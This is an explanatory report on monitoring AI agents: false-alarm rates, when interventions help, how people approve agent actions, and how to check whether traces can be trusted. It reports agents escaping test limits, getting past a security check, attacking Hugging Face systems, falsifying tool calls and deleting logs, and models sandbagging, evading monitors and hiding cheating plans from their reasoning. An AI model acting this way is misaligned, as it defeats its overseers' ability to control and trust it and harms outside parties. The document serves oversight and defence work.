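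OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company added a monitor that could intervene. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it got around the limits of its test environment and published results that it had been told to share only inside the company. In another, it took several steps to get past a security check that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI suspended access to the model.

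A check on each action can miss this kind of behaviour because every step may look acceptable. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to €100 without approval, and the agent pays a €400 claim as four refunds of €100. Each payment passes the check, although nobody approved the total. OpenAI concluded that a monitor must also answer "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" A fixed limit on total refunds per customer would also catch the four refunds, but only if someone had thought to set it.

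The new monitor reads the run as it happens, and can pause it and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the agent continue. The March monitor also received the whole conversation, so the ability to pause the run may be the more important change. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, turned the incidents into tests, and made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done.

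To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before and that all the misses were of low severity. It gives no counts and acknowledges that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action in each replay. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the agent was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it happened to time out before it could run.

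Staff regained limited access after the test. In July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since then. That statement was about internal use and doesn't cover the test runs in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face that month. OpenAI described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately cautious and was still adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

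### How false alarms add up

Seriously harmful runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000,000 runs are harmful. Its monitor reads each run once, detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

true alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About one alert in 12 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, staff will spend about 91 hours reviewing alerts, which is probably manageable for a company with a million runs.

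Now suppose the monitor checks each of 50 steps in a run, with the same 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless run at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The monitor would flag about 49,000 harmless runs, which would take more than 4,000 hours to review. If it still caught 90 harmful runs, only about one flagged run in 540 would be harmful. Bringing false alarms back down to 0.1% of runs would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.002% per step.

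A monitor's errors aren't independent. If it misinterprets an unusual instruction, it may flag the same run repeatedly. The false alarms then fall on fewer runs than the formula predicts, and the developers of those runs will find the monitor especially irritating.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on the response. With Claude Code's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call, a run with 100 calls would have about a 33% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), again assuming independence. That is tolerable when the agent tries another way, but if every block woke an engineer, the company would soon turn the classifier off.

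A second check can reduce how many alerts reach people. In the million-run example, suppose a slower monitor rereads the flagged runs, dismisses 95% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones. Staff would then receive about 86 true alerts and 50 false ones. The second monitor would wrongly dismiss the other four or five harmful runs that the first had flagged. Anthropic's system also missed a larger number of dangerous actions after it added a second stage.

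### Why predicting a failure doesn't prevent it

Many monitors look for runs that are likely to fail, so that the harness can correct them. But an intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time without intervention. The monitor flags 80% of the runs that would fail, and the harness rescues a quarter of those, or 6% of all runs. The monitor also flags 20% of the runs that would succeed, and the harness spoils half of those, or 7% of all runs. The success rate therefore falls from 70% to 69%.

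| Per 1,000 runs | Would fail | Would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 300 | 700 |
| Flagged | 240 | 140 |
| Result changed by the intervention | 60 rescued | 70 spoiled |

The rescues raise the success rate by 6 percentage points and the spoiled runs lower it by 7, so the agent succeeds 69% of the time instead of 70%, even though most of the monitor's flags were correct.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this trade-off as a formula. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it spoils. Then

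change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

The change is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In the example, r is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 and d is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the interventions help only if the agent fails more than a third of the time. With the same r and d, an agent that failed 40% of the time would gain 2 points.

Better prediction helps less than one might expect. A perfect predictor would flag all 300 failing runs and no others, but if the harness still rescued only a quarter of them, the gain would be 7.5 points.

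Vasudev and colleagues tested this with a small model trained to predict failure. On tasks it had not seen in training, its score for ranking failing examples as riskier than successful ones was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model predicted that failure was likely, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tried each response with and without an adjustment for the predictor's overconfidence. The table shows the success rate without intervention, then the best of the four results with intervention.

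| Agent model | HotPotQA (questions needing several facts) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The interventions helped only on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed and there were few successful runs to disrupt. Even there, the gains were small. The largest was 2.8 points, which Vasudev and colleagues treat more as evidence of a positive effect than as a precise estimate of its size.

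Most of the damage on the question-answering tasks came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to give the right answer. The agent abandoned that answer and began an unnecessary search, which led to more interventions. On HotPotQA with Qwen, the agent had a success rate of 57% without intervention. Intervening at random steps, at the same rate as the predictor, reduced this to 49%. The predictor did little better at its normal setting, with 51%, and reached 54% at its best. A rule that only allowed intervention after step 5 gave 53%.

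The researchers also estimated that if the harness intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, success on HotPotQA would rise by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would add about 7 to 11 points. However, that requires a reliable way to choose and a task the agent can safely repeat, so it wouldn't work for issuing refunds.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention to estimate p, r and d before using a monitor. Their own trial of 50 household tasks correctly predicted a gain. But the agent succeeded on only about 11% of those tasks, or roughly five per set of runs, so the estimate of how often intervention spoils a good run rests on very few cases. An agent can also succeed at a task once and fail the next time without any intervention, which makes both r and d look larger than they are. *Online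 Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) therefore calls for repeating the paired runs with and without intervention, which is also the remedy for replays.

### Correcting agents at work

The best evidence from daily use comes from Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the company's coding agents. Every few steps, it checks whether the agent has departed from the user's instructions, got stuck in a loop or kept making faulty tool calls. If so, it adds advice, hidden from the user, to the agent's next input. Classifiers found at least one of these problems in 29% of nearly 43,000 runs from before the monitor was introduced.

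A model judge rated the agent as recovered in 91% of the runs with one correction and 79% of those with several. There was no comparison group, and many of the agents might have recovered without help. The judge also checked only whether the particular problem ended and the agent made some progress in the next 15 steps, not whether the final result was correct.

Nanda and colleagues also ran a controlled test for 15 days, with corrections switched on for half of the live traffic. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07% of all calls. Tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. These figures are better evidence than the recovery rates. They are averages over all sessions, including the many in which the monitor found nothing to correct, so the effect on corrected runs was probably larger. They don't show whether the agents wrote better code.

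In a sample of cases where the agent didn't recover, the most common reason was that it had ignored the advice (37%). Similarly, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* reports that in nearly all the runs its system turned from success to failure, the advice was correct and timely, but the agent failed to follow it. The paper suggests training agents on runs that include such advice. *Sentry* (2026), a recovery system that shares its name with the error-tracking company, tries to improve the advice instead. It saves lessons from successful repairs and retrieves them when a later task goes wrong in a similar way.

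#### Giving the agent time to recover

Some of Meta's corrections arrived after the agent had already solved the problem. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Share from which the agent recovered | 54.8% | 32.8% |
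| Median steps to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The medians cover only the errors from which the agents recovered. On the desktop tasks, the agents recovered from about a quarter of all errors within two steps. A monitor that waited two steps before correcting an agent would avoid many unnecessary interventions. Newer models may need even fewer interventions, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors on the desktop tasks, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

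Waiting for an agent to correct itself makes sense after a wrong click or a failed search, but not when its next action could send money to the wrong customer, because it can't always get the money back even if it notices the mistake.

Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, from up to five recent steps, whether an agent would recover from an error. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified 64% of the errors that went unresolved, and 72% of its warnings were correct. The researchers did not run any interventions, so nobody knows whether acting on these warnings would help. The results from *The Intervention Paradox* are a good reason to test this.

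### How people approve and interrupt agents

People often approve an agent's risky actions without looking closely, so asking for their approval may not be safer than relying on a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests they read plans more carefully than commands.

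Anthropic then paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

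Using both would have added little, because the testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic made this comparison while it was making auto mode its default. The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, and developers may well be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for major changes to live systems.

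Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

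Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, so many would have little to consult if an approved action later caused trouble.

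#### What makes people interrupt

Many developers watch the agent and step in only when they see a problem. In the same survey, 57% said they did this. Their most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with security:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
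| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A classifier that blocks dangerous commands would not detect most of these problems, because an agent that solves the wrong problem may never do anything dangerous. Developers would like the agent to raise some of these issues itself. For example, 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

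People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users use automatic approval more often but interrupt the agent more often too, though The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as small. Some users seem to move from approving each step to watching the run, which works only while they pay attention.

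Live monitoring is also only part of supervising an agent. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each and divided their supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions. In online discussions, developers said they saved themselves later effort by planning more carefully, having other agents do some of the checking, and writing down advice they would otherwise have to repeat. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise found that oversight begins when developers configure an agent and plan its work.

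Supervision remains tiring even when an agent saves time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision tasks were very or extremely demanding.

Giving people something concrete to check may help. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. They may just be more careful people, but other approval requests can easily include something to check too. The shop's staff have no reason to doubt a request that reads only "Allow refund?", but if it shows the customer's message beside the proposed payment, they can see that the number is 48127 in one and 48172 in the other.

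## Checking whether a trace can be trusted

An employee who compares two order numbers in a trace before approving a refund assumes that the trace shows them correctly. Debugging and grading depend on the same assumption. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey of agent logging that even detailed logs are not always sufficient evidence. A trace can mislead in four ways, and each needs its own check.

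| What can go wrong | In the refund example | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the run is missing | The trace stops before a second refund goes out | Sample events from another system and look for them in the traces |
| Someone, or the agent itself, has changed the record | The trace shows a refund call that never ran | Keep the record where the agent can't write to it, and compare it with the payment provider's log |
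| The written reasoning doesn't reflect what drove the action | The agent cites the refund policy, but was following an instruction hidden in an e-mail | Remove the suspected influence and run the agent again |
| The reader's summary is wrong | A model reports that the agent checked eligibility, when the agent only planned to | Read the passages the summary cites, and some it doesn't cite |

### The traces from the Hugging Face incident

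Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, faced all four problems at once. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. Roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged unauthorised messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

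The investigators worked with about 1,300 traces, all with the raw chain of thought and often many millions of tokens long. They also had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. If the traces averaged three million tokens, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 195,000 hours to read them, or nearly a century of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate this used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free.

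METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI decided what data to share and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Looking for missing runs and missing steps

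Checking for missing traces requires another record of the same events, because the gaps can't be found by reading only the traces that survive. The investigators used the message board as that record. They took 100 random messages, excluding fragments of files, and had an agent search the traces for the action that wrote each one. The share of messages for which it found that action is an estimate of how much of the activity the traces cover.

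OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 traces, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In the first check, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify who wrote only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and identified who wrote 25% of them. A report based on those 285 traces could have looked thorough while missing most of what happened.

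OpenAI then shared 1,196 traces, some of them already in the first set, which it had selected with a simple text search for the message board's address. The investigators drew another 100 messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators conclude that the agents in their traces produced well over 95% of the board's activity. This sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at 94.6%. Many of the traces have gaps, so the investigators estimate that the traces contain a bit over 90% of the board's activity. The 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is 86% to 97%.

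This check could miss an agent that communicated only outside the message board, because OpenAI used the board to select the traces and the investigators used it to test them. The investigators found agents sharing files through outside services, though their searches suggest that this was a small part of the communication.

A shop can run the same check on its refund agent by taking 100 refunds from the payment provider's records and looking for each one in the traces. Even if it finds all 100, up to about 3% of refunds could still be missing from the traces, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03). The shop should also take 100 refund calls from the traces and look for them in the provider's records, because the first check can't catch refunds that appear in a trace but never happened.

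#### Gaps and missing times

Most of the traces from the incident were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some gaps appeared because resets of the agents' working environments wiped recent steps, and an unknown number of traces ended early. In three cases, an agent's message appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours, respectively, after its trace had stopped. The message with the longest delay came from a background program the agent had started earlier, so an agent's programs can keep acting after the last step in its trace.

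The traces also had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times. To work out the order of events, the investigators looked for tool results that happened to contain the real time, and estimated the times in between from the number of messages. For example, if a trace shows 14:00 at message 100 and 14:10 at message 150, the estimate for message 120 is 14:04.

They tested the time estimates by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy in long stretches without any. The estimates were also within a few minutes of 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. The method is good enough to show how the attack developed over several days, but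 it can't always show which of two agents did something first.

Exact times also help investigators match traces with a victim's own records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Matching these to the tool calls in the traces would test more directly than the message board can whether the traces cover the whole attack, because an agent could attack without posting. An intruder won't supply an identifier that links the two sets of records, so an investigator has to match them by time and the content of each request.

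#### What developers share

Outsiders can only check the records they receive. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and share these records with investigators on request. METR wants investigators to have complete traces and to be able to run the models involved, so they can try to reproduce the behaviour.

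### Protecting the record from the agent

An agent may have a reason to change its own trace. Many of the ExploitGym agents believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their traces to check for cheating. At least 20% of the agents studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record. About 7% of the traces contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. These were small tests and easy to spot, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler cases.

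Some agents also edited or deleted log files they could reach. This did not affect the traces the investigators read, because a separate system wrote those. A developer can get the same protection by having the harness send each step, as it happens, to a store on another machine. The store should accept new entries but no changes, and the agent should have no password for it.

A chain of hashes, the fingerprints that can also confirm a rebuilt input, makes later changes visible. Let r₁, r₂, … be the entries in the trace, and let H be the hash function. The store calculates

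h₁ = H(r₁) and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ) for every later entry.

Each fingerprint depends on its own entry and all the entries before it, so if someone changes entry 5, h₅ and every later fingerprint will no longer match. Someone who can rewrite the whole store could also recalculate the chain, so the developer has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere else. Without that copy, nobody would notice if the last 20 entries disappeared.

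A hash chain proves only that an entry hasn't changed since the store received it. If a tool result was false when it arrived, the chain preserves the error. Detecting it requires comparing the entry with an outside record, such as a payment provider's log.

The outside record must also be one that the agent can't alter, and the message board may not have met this condition. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that hosted it, so they could probably have deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators saw attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and they think it unlikely that deletions affected the copy much. However, they had no traces from the days just before OpenAI made the copy.

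A developer can alter traces too. OpenAI stated that the traces were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction but could not independently confirm this. A developer could make such a statement easier to verify by depositing each day's latest fingerprint with an outside body. Anyone could then check whether the traces had changed since that day.

### What the reasoning text leaves out

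Even in a complete and unaltered trace, the only account of the model's reasons is the one the model wrote. Researchers call this account faithful if it matches the computation that produced the action, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one is not enough to establish the other. For example, if an agent writes "I'll say it's refunded so that they stop asking", a monitor can flag the reply whether or not that thought caused it.

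*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning text can be unfaithful and a kind of test for each.

| How the text misleads | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes plausible reasons for it | Add a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint |
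| The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't describe that computation | Change or remove part of the reasoning, and check whether performance drops as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether performance drops |

The best-known results from 2025 come from the first kind of test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so someone reading the reasoning would usually not have learned what changed the answer.

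Those models are old now, but according to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's latest system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) still describe unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the results also depend on where and how researchers deliver the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports differences between the reasoning text and the final answer in models whose weights are public. A good score on one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence about an agent that encounters many kinds of influence in e-mails, web pages and tool results.

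#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

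Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its own reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Davies and Bearman point out that a model that can control its reasoning text won't necessarily use that ability to deceive. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and says Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also says its concerns rest largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

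The decline also appears on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card also reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths when the monitor has the full context, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Lower monitorability makes other safety figures harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour, and we can't tell which from the flag counts alone. For example, if the number of runs with misbehaviour fell from 100 to 80 and the share the monitor caught fell from 80% to 50%, the flags would halve from 80 to 40, even though misbehaviour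 fell by only a fifth.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI rewrote that section to emphasise that the measurement covers only what the model puts in writing.

Some of a model's reasoning may never become text. Media reports suggest that OpenAI's Astra model uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly before the model writes its next word. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. A developer could then record every word the model wrote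 and still have little evidence of how it reached a decision.

### Training against a monitor

It seems natural to train a model by penalising it whenever a monitor finds a bad intention in its reasoning. The trouble is that the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the intention out of the text. Suppose an agent in training earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 point if a monitor flags its reasoning:

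| Behaviour | Passes the test | Monitor flags the reasoning | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 90% | 90% | 0.00 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

Training would reinforce cheating without writing down the plan, because that earns the most. The monitor would then flag 10% of the cheating runs instead of 90%, and the developer might conclude that the training had worked. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would earn 0.90, so training would not favor hiding the plan. It would still favor cheating, which the developer has to correct by fixing the test.

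Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this effect in 2025. According to Ezell and colleagues' summary, strong pressure on the chain of thought, such as penalties for reasoning about cheating, can lead models to hide the behaviour. In the example, the penalty would work if the monitor also caught 70% of the cheating that had no written plan, because such cheating would then earn 0.20, less than honest work. But a monitor that good wouldn't need the written plan to detect cheating.

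A team can create a weaker form of the same pressure without training anything. If the team tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one that produces the fewest alerts about the agent's reasoning, it may pick instructions that make the agent write less about its intentions. It is safer to choose between versions by their actions and results, and to reserve the reasoning for investigation.

The ExploitGym agents worked hard to change the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. A search of all the traces found no agent planning to manipulate its reasoning to fool the scorer. This is encouraging, but the search relied on the reasoning text, so it could have missed an agent that left such a plan out of that text.

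### When the provider shows only a summary

Providers have some good reasons for showing developers only a summary of the reasoning, as in the Codex trace. Competitors could use the raw text to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

A summary adds a second place where information can be lost. Suppose the refund agent's raw reasoning reads "Five lookups failed. The customer won't check today. Say it's done." The summary might read "Preparing a confirmation for the customer". A developer who sees only the summary can't tell whether the agent never considered the failed lookups or the summary left them out. The developer also can't run the tests that change or reword the reasoning, because these require the original text.

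Raw reasoning can be hard to understand. Presumably for this reason, OpenAI's report on one incident printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' original text. Wijk and colleagues had over 100 raw excerpts in their private report on another incident, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. They paraphrased others and marked the places where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. Marking these places is good practice in any summary of reasoning, because it shows the reader where the interpretation is weak.

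Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company. Several companies did this in early 2026, when they shared raw chains of thought with METR for a risk assessment. A customer who buys access to a model is unlikely to get the same terms, and so has to treat the reasoning summary as a hint about where to look and base conclusions on the tool calls and results. The provider may be able to detect more than the customer can. For example, OpenAI says it runs misalignment monitoring on all of Astra's tool use by customers.

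### Why monitors still read the reasoning

An unfaithful explanation can still give a monitor useful evidence. In 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues, a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating under study, while one that read only the actions caught 60%. OpenAI later built 13 evaluations in 24 environments and again found that reading the reasoning was far more effective than reading outputs alone.

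METR researchers also responded to the experiments with hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by making the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through them in writing. The models nearly always revealed that they were using the hint. A model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, but a long plan is harder to carry out that way. This argument will weaken if new designs let models reason more without text.

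The Hugging Face traces also support the reply. Agents often wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task and then continued. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the activity.

Reasoning text is most useful to a reader who treats admissions and denials differently. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of runs, and that its reasoning appears to admit cheating in 0.1% of honest runs. The table shows the chance that a run involved cheating, depending on how openly the agent writes about it:

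| Share of cheating runs in which the agent admits it | Chance of cheating after an admission | Chance of cheating with no admission |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.8% |

Even if the agent admits only one case of cheating in five, an admission raises the probability that it cheated from 1% to 67%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 0.8%. Developers should investigate every admission, but treat the absence of one as little evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

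A team can measure how much an agent's reasoning helps its monitor by running the monitor twice on the same labelled runs, once with the reasoning and once without. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the difference between the two scores for every major model. The difference can shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because monitors have become better at reading actions, so the team should also look at the scores themselves. The benefit also depends on the task. Reasoning helped the model judges of phone agents only slightly, and persuasive reasoning misled some judges of web agents.

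### Checking the model that reads the traces

Anyone who relies on a model's summary of a trace depends on that model's judgement as well as on the trace. Wijk and colleagues ran 12 searches over all their traces, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For every section of a trace, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports on them.

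The investigators found several kinds of error:

- While preparing a chart, one agent left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another agent reported differences between two sets of traces that didn't exist.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real.
- An early search for deception failed to pick up the falsified tool calls. A later search looked specifically for tampering and found many, but it also missed several known cases.
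- An agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code with an innocent description. The model's account of this didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive.

As in the last error, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading, so its summaries may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

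They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI readers. Their report doesn't give an overall error rate, so nobody knows how many mistakes remain.

To check a summary for false claims, a person opens the passages it cites. In the refund example, if the summary states that the agent confirmed eligibility at step 12, the reader should find a tool result there, not just the agent's plan to check. The reader also needs to see the surrounding steps, because a short excerpt can be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found many excerpts hard to interpret without context, and often had to accept their agents' account.

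To look for tampering that a model missed, a person has to read traces in which the model found none. Suppose a model marks 1,200 traces as free of tampering, and someone reads a random 60 of them and finds no tampering either. At 95% confidence, up to about 4.9% of the 1,200 traces, or 58, could still contain tampering (1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049). That limit assumes the person would recognise tampering in a trace millions of tokens long. A team can test this by planting a few known cases among the 60.

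An ordinary program can do some checks without a model's judgement, such as counting refund calls, comparing order numbers or finding every trace that contains a given address. A second model from another company can repeat the other checks, which reduces the risk of missing the same errors the agent missed. If the two models disagree, a person should read the trace.
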